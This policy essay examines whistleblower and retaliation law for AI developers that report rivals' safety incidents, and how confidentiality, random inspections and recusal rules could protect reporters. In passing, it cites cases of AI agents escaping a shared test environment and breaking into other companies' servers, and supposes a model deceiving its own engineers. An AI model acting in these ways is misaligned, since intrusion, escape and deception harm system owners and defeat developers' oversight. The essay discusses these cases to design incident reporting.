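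The section also limits its coverage to disclosures made to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It does not list the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's incident reports.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", according to the definitions on FindLaw. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds it unclear whether this covers most of a laboratory's security staff or only part of its safety team. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The section does not cover contractors or outside evaluators. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, had recommended safe harbours for evaluators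 as well as protection for whistleblowers. Irregular, which knew about all four developers' break-ins, could not have relied on SB 53 if a client had dropped it for telling the state.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the same code, covers every employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency, even if the suspected violator is not the employer. In *Cardenas v. M. Fanaian, D.D.S.* (2015), a state appeals court upheld a dental worker's claim under this law. Her employer had dismissed her after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring.

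An employee of company A would probably have the same protection after reporting that company B had illegally concealed a critical safety incident. But companies can leave many dangerous events unreported without breaking a reporting law. California officials decided that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported, so a rival's engineer who reported it would have needed to point to some other law for protection, such as a computer-crime statute.

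New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. However, the danger must come from an activity, policy or practice "of the employer", so the law doesn't protect people who report a danger from a rival's practices.

California's penalties are also small. The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliating, an amount the Institute for Law & AI considers too small to deter companies with revenues above $500 million. The threat of a private lawsuit matters more. Under SB 53, a court can order the company to stop retaliating before the case ends, and the court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence.

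### Europe's wider protection

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive comes closest to covering peer reports. From August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies it to people who report breaches of the Act. The Directive covers breaches in the organisation where a person works and in any other organisation with which they have had contact through work. An engineer at company A who found company B's agents on a shared supplier's system would have a good argument that they had contact with company B through work.

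The Directive protects contractors, shareholders, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation at work because of the report. Covering relatives matters in AI because couples in the Bay Area often both work in the industry, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

To qualify, a person needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law. They can go straight to an authority, but they can normally go public only if the authorities have failed to act or if there is imminent danger. A serious incident does not necessarily breach the AI Act, though failing to report one may.

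The Directive's ban on retaliation extends beyond employers, including to blacklisting across an industry and the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services. The Directive also protects legal entities that a reporting person owns, works for or is connected with through work. If an engineer at company A reported company B, and B responded by cancelling its contract with A, A might have a claim.

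This protection requires an individual reporter, because the Directive defines a reporting person as a natural person. If company A filed the report in its own name, B could argue that no protected person had reported anything. Company A could reduce this risk by having a named employee submit the report, but it is uncertain whether a court would accept that, and each member state implements the Directive through its own law.

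### The pending federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to a regulatory or law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, Congress, or someone with authority inside their own company.

The bill covers security lapses that could allow the theft of advanced AI technology, and "AI violations". An AI violation can be a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Neither definition requires the employer to be at fault, so an employee of company A could report company B. But an incident that B handled properly might not qualify, unless the employee reasonably believed it broke a federal law.

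The bill restrains only an "employer", which it defines as someone who pays the covered individual for work, so Company B could refuse to hire A's engineer without breaching it. An engineer who had previously worked for B would be better protected, because the bill also forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". That might stop B from cancelling the engineer's remaining equity.

A successful claimant would get their job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Contracts could not waive these rights or force the worker into arbitration first. A worker would have to complain to the Department of Labor before suing, and the bill borrows its rules for those complaints from an aviation statute that allows only 90 days. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year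 limit, but that limit applies to lawsuits. Unless Congress clarifies the deadline for complaints, a worker who waited more than 90 days might also lose the right to sue.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups urged the responsible committee to back it. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley then tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500.

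*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on December 1. If the whistleblower provisions do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### Laws that bind the reported company

A few American laws limit retaliation by people other than the reporter's employer. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects an individual who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Company B could not win a trade-secret case against company A's engineer for such a disclosure. But the immunity covers only an "individual", so it does not clearly protect company A if it makes the same disclosure itself.

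Federal criminal law is broader in one respect. Since 2002 it has been a crime to harm any person, including by interfering with their livelihood, in retaliation for giving a federal law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal offence. In federal statutes "person" normally includes companies, so a supplier that cut off a customer for giving such information could in theory be prosecuted. However, the law gives the customer no right to sue, and it probably does not cover reports to a state emergency office.

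California's anti-SLAPP statute also makes it hard to punish a report with a lawsuit. A person or company sued over a statement to the government can ask the court to dismiss the case early. The plaintiff must then show a probability of winning, and a defendant whose request succeeds normally recovers its legal fees. The statute would protect company A against a weak defamation suit, but it wouldn't restore a cancelled contract.

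### Safe harbours for organisations

Banks, hospitals and companies under cyberattack have immunities written with organisations in mind. These mostly stop lawsuits rather than commercial retaliation.

A US bank that reports a possible violation of law to a government agency is not liable to anyone for doing so under federal law, state law or a contract, so a customer cannot sue it for breaking a promise of confidentiality. The immunity also covers the bank's directors, employees and agents. A similar rule would solve a problem for AI developers, since much of what they know about each other will come under non-disclosure agreements.

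Courts disagree about whether a bank must act in good faith to claim this immunity. In *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), a federal appeals court required a good-faith suspicion that a law might have been broken. Another appeals court rejected any good-faith requirement in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). The second reading would be dangerous for AI because a developer could forge its logs, accuse a rival, and be immune from the rival's lawsuit. Banks seldom compete with the customers they report, so they have less reason to lie than AI developers reporting their rivals.

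The Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986 gives anyone who provides a professional review body with information about a doctor's competence or conduct immunity from damages, unless the information is false and they knew it was false. The immunity does not prevent other retaliation, such as a hospital dismissing a nurse who gave information or a doctor no longer referring patients to a colleague who did. It also protects a person who passed on a false accusation without caring whether it was true, which an AI safe harbour should not do.

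The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest match to what AI companies do. It lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the technical signs of an attack, with one another and the government. Any sharing must be for a cybersecurity purpose, and companies must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. A company that follows these rules is immune from private lawsuits over the sharing, and exchanging such information with a competitor does not by itself breach federal antitrust law.

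Hugging Face could probably have used this Act to share technical details of the July attack. But a developer might have no cyber threat indicator to share if it learned that a rival's model had deceived the rival's own engineers inside a laboratory. The Act also bars governments from using shared information to regulate anyone's lawful activities. This encourages companies to share, but it makes the Act poorly suited to reports meant to lead to action against an unsafe developer.

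Companies deciding whether to share sensitive information need to know that their immunity will still exist next month, but at the beginning of December 2026 the Act was in force only until December 11. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) notes that the Act has lapsed twice since its original expiry date in September 2025. The House's version of the defence bill would extend it to 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul will accept a long renewal only if it includes a provision on speech.

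### Why retaliation is hard to prove

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for making a report. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and the executive may not have the documents needed to settle it.

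A person who claims retaliation usually has to prove that they made a protected report, that the company knew about it, that the company harmed them, and that the report was a cause of the harm. Causation is normally the hardest to prove, but laws can make this easier by shifting some of the burden of proof to the company.

SB 53 does this in two steps:

1. The employee shows that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in what happened to them. It need not be the only reason or the main one.
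2. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the report.

The federal bill would adopt the same approach through the aviation statute. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a case about a financial whistleblower law with the same rules, the US Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove the employer intended to retaliate.

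Suppose a judge is sure a report contributed to an engineer's dismissal, but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the company would have dismissed the engineer anyway. If the engineer had to prove that the report made the difference, they would lose, because the chance of that is only 40 percent. Under SB 53 the engineer wins, because the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. That standard has no official percentage, but lawyers often put it at around 75 percent, and the company has reached only 60.

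The EU Directive goes further by requiring courts to presume retaliation once a person shows that they reported and then suffered a detriment. Whoever caused the detriment must then prove that they had justified grounds. As worded, the presumption covers harm to the reporting person, so a company that loses a contract because of its employee's report may still have to prove causation itself.

Company A would find that difficult, because an AI supplier changes its prices, usage limits and available models all the time and can nearly always cite a shortage of computing capacity or a security concern. If company A reported confidentially, it must also show that B found out who filed the report.

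A presumption of retaliation would work well for some acts by suppliers and badly for others. Suppose a supplier cuts off 2 percent of its customers each quarter for ordinary reasons, and retaliates by cutting off a fifth of the remaining customers who report it. Of every 1,000 customers who report it, the supplier cuts off 20 for ordinary reasons and 196 in retaliation, so 91 percent of the cut-offs are retaliatory.

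Now suppose the supplier raises prices for 40 percent of customers anyway and punishes a fifth of the other reporters with a price rise. Among 1,000 reporters, that makes 400 ordinary increases and 120 retaliatory ones, so only 23 percent of the increases are retaliatory. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a law should presume retaliation when a supplier cancels a reporter's access, and require more evidence when it raises the price.

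### A remedy for a company that loses its supplier

An employee can get their old job back, but a company that loses access to a model may lose its customers before a court hears the case. It needs access to continue while it finds a replacement model.

The EU's Unfair Trading Practices Directive of 2019 forbids a company that buys food from a smaller supplier to threaten or punish that supplier for complaining to the authorities or cooperating with an investigation. The rule covers only suppliers with annual revenue of up to €350 million, and only if the buyer is in a higher revenue bracket. A similar rule would suit startups that depend on a large developer's model, though it would have to protect the buyer instead of the supplier.

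American petrol station owners have a stronger remedy. Under the Petroleum Marketing Practices Act of 1978, an oil company can end a station's franchise only for reasons the Act permits, and must usually give 90 days' notice. An owner who sues has to prove only that the franchise ended, and the company must then prove it had a permitted reason. A court can also order the company to keep the franchise going during the case, and the test for granting that order is more lenient than usual.

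An AI law could combine these two ideas. If a supplier cancelled a company's access within, say, a year of the company's report, it would have to continue the service on the existing terms for up to 180 days unless it showed that it had an independent reason to cancel. The supplier could still suspend access immediately for an urgent security threat, subject to a quick review. A supplier that had retaliated would also have to compensate the company for the cost of switching and for profits lost in the meantime.

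In the earlier model of a company deciding whether to report, retaliation cost the company $20 million and the rival had a 60 percent chance of identifying it. The report was worth −$9 million. If continued supply reduced the cost of retaliation to $5 million, the report would be worth 0.3 × $10 million − 0.6 × $5 million, or zero. The company would no longer lose by reporting, but a legislature would still need to penalize silence or provide some other benefit to make it report.

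This remedy would do little for the largest developers, because they mostly do not run their products on each other's models. They are more likely to respond to a report by filing one of their own. The law should accept an honest counter-report, as with other true reports filed to do harm, instead of treating it as retaliation.

### Whether companies would have to keep dealing with rivals

Suppliers could object that this forces them to help their competitors. US law generally lets a company choose its customers. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court gave three reasons to be cautious about forcing a company to share with rivals: the company may invest less in something it has to share, courts are poorly suited to setting prices and terms, and contact between competitors may help them collude.

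These concerns apply less to a short extension of an existing contract. The supplier has already agreed to the price, so a court would not need to set one, and having to serve a paying customer for another 180 days is unlikely to discourage investment in a new model. The supplier can still end the relationship for any reason unrelated to the report. Employment law works similarly in most American states, where a company may dismiss a worker for almost any reason except a few forbidden ones.

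A company that expected to lose its contract might still abuse the rule by filing a report to gain another six months. The law could exclude reports filed after the supplier had given notice or begun a documented review of the account, and deny protection to anyone who reported in bad faith. Some companies would still file early, and a supplier might have to serve a few of them for longer than it wanted.

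Suppliers might also adapt before anyone reports them. They could refuse to serve rivals at all, or offer only contracts that expire every month. A law could treat a refusal to renew as a cancellation, but stopping a supplier from turning away new customers would require the general duty to deal that the Supreme Court warned against in *Trinko*. Startups might then have fewer suppliers, which is a good reason to keep the period short.

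Continued supply makes most sense for a standard service that the developer sells to thousands of customers. In joint research, by contrast, the two companies may share unpublished results, security plans and access to each other's staff. Ordering them to keep exchanging secrets after one has accused the other could create new risks, so the Texas court's point in *Bohatch* about trust is persuasive here. But the court left Bohatch to bear nearly all the losses that followed from her honest report. A better rule would let the accused company leave the partnership but make it pay for the losses its departure caused.

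## Hiding the reporter's identity

A company cannot easily punish a reporter it cannot identify, so secrecy might prevent retaliation that is hard to prove in court afterwards. If a report is anonymous, even the body that receives it doesn't know who filed it. If it is confidential, only that body knows. The body can de-identify a report before sharing it by removing the reporter's name and other details that would reveal it.

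An agency cannot check which companies have met a legal duty to report if the reports are anonymous. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that most mandatory systems that collect reports from companies either keep the reporter's name confidential or do not hide it at all, possibly for this reason.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The best-known example of de-identification is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of errors and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine pilots and suspend their licences, so it gave the job of running the system to NASA, the space agency, which does not regulate airlines. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude:

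1. The pilot describes the event on a form and writes a name and telephone number on a detachable strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the pilot with questions.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no record of the name.
4. The analysts remove or blur dates, times and other details that could identify the pilot, and can then add the report to a public database.

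The stamped strip proves that the pilot filed a report. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, as long as the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and has had a clean record for five years. The FAA also may not use the report as evidence against the pilot. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with the pilot's name attached.

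The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had shown, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The same article describes a less successful copy that NASA also runs for railways. Only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. A trusted intermediary is evidently not enough if companies see little benefit in taking part.

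An AI developer with a duty to report its rivals could keep a receipt like the stamped strip and produce it only if someone accused it of staying silent. But the rest of the aviation model suits peer reports less well. A pilot usually reports their own mistake and gains protection from punishment, whereas a company reporting a rival isn't admitting a mistake and doesn't need that protection. De-identification also works partly because thousands of pilots fly similar routes in similar aircraft. If a developer reports that a rival's agent entered a particular server on a particular night, those details identify the reporter. The receiving body could remove them from a warning to the whole industry, but its investigators would still need them as evidence.

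### How a company works out who reported it

A developer that learns it is being investigated can infer that somebody has probably reported it. It can then ask who knew enough to do so, as the sheriff in Winkler County did when he identified the two nurses behind an anonymous letter. Each question from investigators narrows the list of suspects. If they request the logs for one night in May, the developer can look up which outside systems its agents touched that night and suspect the owners of those systems.

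The number of companies that could be suspected of reporting an incident depends on how many could have known about it, which may be far fewer than the number of developers. Only Irregular knew that models from four developers had escaped from the same test environment. If a regulator had asked all four developers about that environment, each could have guessed that Irregular was the source, even if the regulator kept its name secret.

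### Inspecting without a report

*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) proposes a way to protect a reporter even when there is only one suspect. In its model, an authority relies on an insider's messages to decide when to act against someone who may be misbehaving. That person can threaten to punish the insider if the authority acts.

If the authority acts only after a message, an insider who believes this threat stays silent, the authority does nothing, and the person who made the threat never has to carry it out. The authority can make the threat harder to maintain by sometimes acting without a message. The person then has to either punish an insider who may have said nothing or let the matter pass and show that the threat was empty. Silence also protects the insider less, because an inspection may come anyway.

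Suppose someone files a report in 100 of 1,000 cases. The receiving body inspects all 100 and a random 20 percent of the other 900.

| | Cases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Someone filed a report | 100 | 100 |
| Nobody filed a report | 900 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 |

Only 36 percent of inspections (100 out of 280) now follow a report, instead of all of them. If four companies are equally likely to have filed a report, the chance that any particular one prompted a given inspection is 9 percent. If only one company could have known about the incident, the chance is 36 percent.

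The company in the earlier model expected to gain $3 million from a report but lose $12 million to retaliation, for a net loss of $9 million. If the expected loss is proportional to the rival's suspicion, it falls to 36 percent of $12 million for a sole suspect and 9 percent for one of four. The report is then worth about −$1.3 million to a sole suspect and +$1.9 million to one of four. The rival might still retaliate on a 36 percent suspicion, especially if it would lose little by doing so. It would probably be more reluctant to retaliate against four companies when at least three had done nothing.

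Chassang and Padró i Miquel also conclude that the authority should not act on every report. If it inspected after only 70 of the 100 reports, there would be 250 inspections, and 28 percent of them would follow a report. A developer that was not inspected could also no longer be sure that nobody had reported it. But 30 reports would go uninspected, which is hard to defend if one of them concerns an agent that is still breaking into computers. The receiving body could reach the same 28 percent by inspecting after every report and raising the random inspection rate from 20 to about 29 percent. That would add 77 inspections, but it seems the better option for serious incidents.

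A new agency would not need to begin with this many inspections. The paper's broad advice is to get people to complain first and strengthen enforcement later, while ensuring that an inspection reveals no more about whether someone reported. The agency could start by inspecting after 20 percent of reports and in 4 percent of other cases. The share of inspections that follow a report would still be 36 percent. Once companies began reporting, the agency could raise both rates fivefold without exposing anyone further, though it would need a separate rule for emergencies from the start.

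With so few frontier developers, random inspections would be a noticeable burden. If a case means one developer in one month, five developers produce 60 cases a year. At the rates in the table, they would face about 17 inspections a year, or more than three each. Random inspections also have to look like those prompted by a report. If inspectors usually requested a general sample of logs, a request about one night in May would stand out, so they would have to request a broad range of records every time and find the relevant night among them.

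### The experiment in Bangladesh

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea by surveying 2,245 workers at a large Bangladeshi garment manufacturer by phone. They asked the workers whether their supervisor had threatened, physically hurt or sexually harassed them in the past year. The company's senior managers wanted to know how common this was and had agreed to receive the overall results.

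Interviewers asked some randomly chosen workers directly. With the others, they used a method called hard garbling, in which a computer records every "yes" as "yes" but changes about a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". Interviewers explained this beforehand and checked that the workers understood. Someone who saw a "yes" next to a worker's name could not tell whether it came from the worker or the computer.

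Researchers can still estimate the true total. If 5 of 100 workers say yes, the computer changes about 19 of the other 95 answers to yes and records about 24. Anyone who knows the rate at which it changes answers can work back from 24 to 5, but a single recorded "yes" has only about a one-in-five chance of being the worker's own answer.

| Behaviour by the supervisor | Reported when asked directly | Increase with hard garbling | 95% range for the increase |
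|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 0.4 to 8.7 |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 0.7 to 8.1 |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 1.0 to 8.6 |

Boudreau and colleagues state in their abstract that, in relative terms, reports of threats rose by 45 percent, of physical harassment by 290 percent and of sexual harassment by 271 percent. The two largest increases were from very low rates, and the ranges in the table are wide, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Nobody independently checked the workers' answers, so some of the additional reports could be false.

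The experiment also tested a simpler protection, in which interviewers did not ask some workers about their production line or their supervisor's name. This had no clear effect on reporting, and it kept the company from learning which supervisors were responsible. Removing details may therefore reassure people less than giving them a believable way to deny that they reported. The comparison is not entirely fair to the simpler protection, because the researchers had already promised every worker confidentiality.

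An employer must act cautiously on garbled answers, since some of the supervisors they implicate have done nothing wrong. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023), a summary by the researchers, suggests responding with training or a more thorough yearly review, and says that firing a manager would require further investigation. An agency that invented accusations against AI companies in the same way could cause serious harm if its files leaked. Random inspections are safer because they make it unclear who reported without putting a false accusation on record.

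The benefit might fade as people adapt. Boudreau and colleagues warn that managers may punish suspected reporters more severely, and that workers may start to accuse managers who behave well. Rival companies would have a stronger reason than garment workers to make false accusations. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau 2026), the registration of a follow-up trial, describes the original study as the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory. The new trial is meant to compare higher and lower rates of garbling among 5,377 workers, and the registration lists no results yet.

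### Reports that wait for a second report

People who know something damaging often do not want to be the first to say it. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, suggest letting them leave the information with a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only under conditions set in advance. For example, a victim of sexual harassment could instruct the intermediary to send a complaint to the authorities only if at least one other person accuses the same individual. Otherwise the complaint stays private. Ayres and Unkovic also discuss using escrows for corporate whistleblowing.

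For AI incidents, an escrow might reassure a developer that fears being the only accuser, but often only one developer will know of the incident. Suppose four rivals each have an independent 20 percent chance of learning of an incident. The chance that at least one of them knows is 59 percent, but the chance that at least two know is only 18 percent. Even if every rival that knew left a report with the intermediary, more than two-thirds of the incidents known to at least one rival would stay in the escrow, waiting for a second report.

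The Bangladeshi data show the same problem in a real workplace. VoxDev estimates that 40 percent of production teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, but only 8 percent of those teams had a second. For physical harassment, the figures were 25 and 14 percent. A rule requiring a second complaint would have missed most of these teams.

The intermediary could release reports more often by matching any two about the same developer, even if they describe different incidents, and this would help reveal a pattern. But a large developer with many customers would eventually draw two weak reports, while a small one with a single grave incident might never draw a second report.

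Matching reports can also mislead. Two developers may have heard the same rumour from a shared supplier, or may have agreed to accuse a third. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, identify a less obvious weakness when the punishment is large compared with what the offender gains. Someone who has already harmed one person then has good reason not to harm another, so a genuine victim is less likely to be one of several. Each potential accuser is also more willing to speak if they expect others to do so. Accusations then depend heavily on what people expect from one another and can be very weak evidence of what happened. If two matching reports were enough to get a developer's model suspended, rivals might similarly pay more attention to each other's plans than to the evidence.

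An escrow should therefore be optional, and its intermediary should have instructions to immediately release any report of a continuing danger. A match between reports can justify investigating sooner but should not count as proof.

### What secrecy costs

A developer accused of an incident needs to see the evidence to answer it. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the US Supreme Court considered the case of William Greene, an executive at a defence contractor who had lost his security clearance and then his job because of statements by informants he could neither identify nor question. The Court ruled in his favour because neither Congress nor the President had clearly authorised the government to deny him the chance to identify and question them. A legislature could give an AI agency clearer authority, but a heavy penalty based on a hidden witness's statements would still be unfair and open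 to challenge.

This conflict is less common than it looks, because the receiving body can use a report as a lead and get the evidence from the reported developer. If the developer's own logs show its agent entering another company's server, the developer can explain or dispute them without knowing who complained. The reporter's identity matters when the case depends on the reporter's word or records, perhaps because the developer has deleted its own. The reporter's motive then also matters, and the developer can reasonably ask to examine it.

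Anonymity also makes a report harder to follow up. Investigators may need to ask whether a server's clock was accurate or whether anyone had altered a log, but they can't directly contact a reporter they can't identify. An online mailbox where the reporter can receive questions anonymously would help, provided the reporter keeps checking it. An anonymous reporter may also have to come forward and prove they wrote the report to claim protection from retaliation or immunity like the banks' safe harbour.

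A company could use anonymity to lie about a rival. The agency receiving the report could not punish a reporter it can't identify, and it would not know that the accusation came from a competitor. If the report is confidential instead, the agency knows who sent it and can ask about conflicts of interest, compare a company's reports over time and punish a lie.

### When only the receiving body knows the name

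Confidentiality keeps most of these advantages, so it is the obvious compromise. How well it protects the reporter depends on how they learned of the incident.

| How the company learned of the incident | Who the rival would suspect | Protection from confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| The rival's agent broke into its servers | The companies whose servers the agent entered | Weak if it was the only one |
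| A supplier told several customers | The supplier and all those customers | Fairly good |
| It hired one of the rival's engineers | The engineer and the new employer | Weak if few people have left recently |
| It tested the rival's public model | Anyone with access to the model | Strong |

Confidentiality fails most often when the reporting company was the victim of a break-in, which is also when its evidence is usually best. But a victim may need secrecy less, since it can defend its report as self-protection and may want to go public anyway, as Hugging Face did. The other case where confidentiality is weak is more worrying, because the rival may retaliate against an engineer who said nothing.

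The receiving body also has to keep the reporter's identity secret. Drawing on the aviation system, it could have a small intake office that knows the names and questions the reporters, and separate investigators who receive only the facts they need. A lawsuit could still expose the name if either side's lawyers can demand the agency's files. In a survey cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, 72 percent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected their reports from such demands. A legislature could give peer reports that protection unless a court finds the reporter's identity essential to a fair hearing.

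When companies are required to report, confidentiality with these safeguards seems better than anonymity. Individuals should still be able to report anonymously, because an engineer may want to warn the authorities without telling their own employer. The receiving body could treat an anonymous report as a reason to look for evidence, but should not punish a developer based on it alone.

No agency can guarantee that a reporter's name will stay secret, so it should explain the exceptions before anyone files. The EU's Whistleblower Directive is a useful model. Authorities normally need the reporter's consent to reveal their identity to anyone outside the staff handling the report. They may reveal it without consent if the law requires this for an investigation or court case, including to protect the accused's right to a defence. They must first warn the reporter and give their reasons in writing,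 unless the warning would jeopardise the investigation or court case. An AI law would have to extend these rules to companies that report.

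## Recusal and disqualification when competitors judge competitors

Someone has to decide whether a report is true and what should happen to the reported developer. Under the state AI laws, reports go to government offices, which may lack technical staff and may ask for help from people who work for or own shares in another developer.

Recusal means that a decision-maker withdraws from a case because of a conflict of interest. Disqualification means that a rule or another authority removes them. Both change who judges a report, but a competitor can still file one and give evidence, even if it would be unsuitable as a judge. If developer A reports developer B, their rivalry is a reason to check A's evidence carefully, not to reject the report.

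In US federal agencies, the Administrative Procedure Act bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide it, though the employee may still appear in public proceedings as a witness or as counsel. The rule does not apply to the people who head the agency.

Recusal alone is a weak protection because the person with the conflict decides whether it matters. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in a case about army surveillance of civilians. The losing side then asked Justice William Rehnquist, who had defended the surveillance programme before Congress as a Justice Department lawyer, to withdraw. Rehnquist ruled on the request himself, decided that he had been neither counsel nor a material witness in the case, and let his vote stand.

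### Optometrists who judged their rivals

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973) is probably the closest precedent for one AI developer judging another. The Alabama Optometric Association admitted only independent practitioners, and it accused optometrists employed by Lee Optical of unprofessional conduct for taking those jobs. The state's Board of Optometry, whose members all belonged to the association, could revoke their licences.

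Half of Alabama's optometrists were company employees, so the board members could expect more patients if those employees lost their licences. The Supreme Court agreed that a lower court could disqualify the members because of this financial interest. The lower court had asked only whether an average person in their position might be tempted, not whether the members were actually biased.

The board members would have gained only indirectly, and they would have shared the gain with every other independent optometrist in the state. There are far fewer frontier AI developers, so each could expect a larger share of a suspended rival's business.

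In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed one faction of a profession to control the board regulating the whole profession. Texas required four of the six members of its optometry board to belong to an association that excluded optometrists with "commercial" practices, such as large chains. Rogers, a leading commercial optometrist who held one of the other seats, challenged the rule. The Court held that Texas could choose a majority likely to enforce its laws faithfully. It found that Rogers had no right to a sympathetic board, but would have a right to an impartial hearing if the board brought disciplinary charges against him.

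A legislature could apply the same distinction to AI by letting developers help write technical standards but forbidding them to decide whether a particular rival had broken one.

### Investigators and witnesses on the board

A body that receives AI incident reports may want the same experts to investigate a report and rule on it. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court held that having the same people do both does not by itself deny a fair hearing. Wisconsin's medical board had investigated a doctor and planned to decide whether to suspend his licence. The Court presumed that the members were honest and could change their minds after hearing his side. It treated cases in which a judge has a financial interest in the outcome differently, because the risk of bias in them is too high.

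The Court added that special facts could make even an ordinary board unfair. The Court of Civil Appeals of Texas found such facts in *Rogers v. Texas Optometry Board* (1980). Two members of the optometry board had decided during a lunch break to investigate the optometrist Bernard Rogers. One put on a disguise, gave a false name and had his eyes examined. He then filed a complaint that Rogers had skipped required steps, and the two members were the only witnesses against him.

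Both members stepped aside from the decision, and a third withdrew because he was related to Rogers. The remaining three suspended Rogers for a month. The court overturned the suspension because those three had to decide whether to believe Rogers or colleagues they worked closely with. It thought the withdrawals had made this worse by leaving fewer people to deliberate. A dissenting judge objected that the ruling contradicted *Withrow*, which presumes that board members act honestly.

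The majority's reasoning is persuasive for a small panel on which AI developers have permanent seats. If developer A's representative reports developer B and then leaves the room, the other members still have to decide whether their colleague is telling the truth, and they may need that colleague's vote in the next case.

### Choosing the judge

A person can influence a case by helping to select the judge. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co., Inc.* (2009) began with a $50 million verdict against a coal company in West Virginia. Before the appeal, the company's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's highest court, more than Benjamin's other supporters and his own campaign committee spent together. Benjamin won by fewer than 50,000 votes, refused three times to withdraw from the case, and joined decisions that overturned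 the verdict.

The Supreme Court ruled that Benjamin should have withdrawn, although it did not find that he had actually favoured the company. It compared Blankenship to someone who chooses the judge in his own case without the other side's consent, according to the extract in Ballotpedia's *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co*. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co* explains that a serious risk of bias was enough to require him to withdraw, because a person with a stake in the case had a disproportionate influence on the election. The ruling left the limits of that principle unclear, and Chief Justice John Roberts listed 40 unanswered questions in his dissent.

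### When competitors control the regulator

The U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) was about antitrust law, not the fairness of a hearing. Practising dentists held six of the eight seats on North Carolina's dental board. State law did not say whether teeth whitening counted as dentistry, but after dentists complained that other businesses were charging less for it, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering those businesses and their suppliers to stop. Many of the letters warned of criminal liability.

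States are normally immune from federal antitrust law when they restrict competition. The Court held that a state board controlled by people active in the market has this immunity only if the state clearly authorised the restriction and actively supervises the board. The supervisor cannot be a market participant and must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions. The supervisor must also review the substance of a decision, and having the power to review it is not enough.

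The Court was concerned that people who compete in a market can confuse their own interests with the public's. It did not question the dentists' good faith. If a state let a panel of AI developers order B's model off the market and no official reviewed the order, B might be able to sue the other developers under antitrust law.

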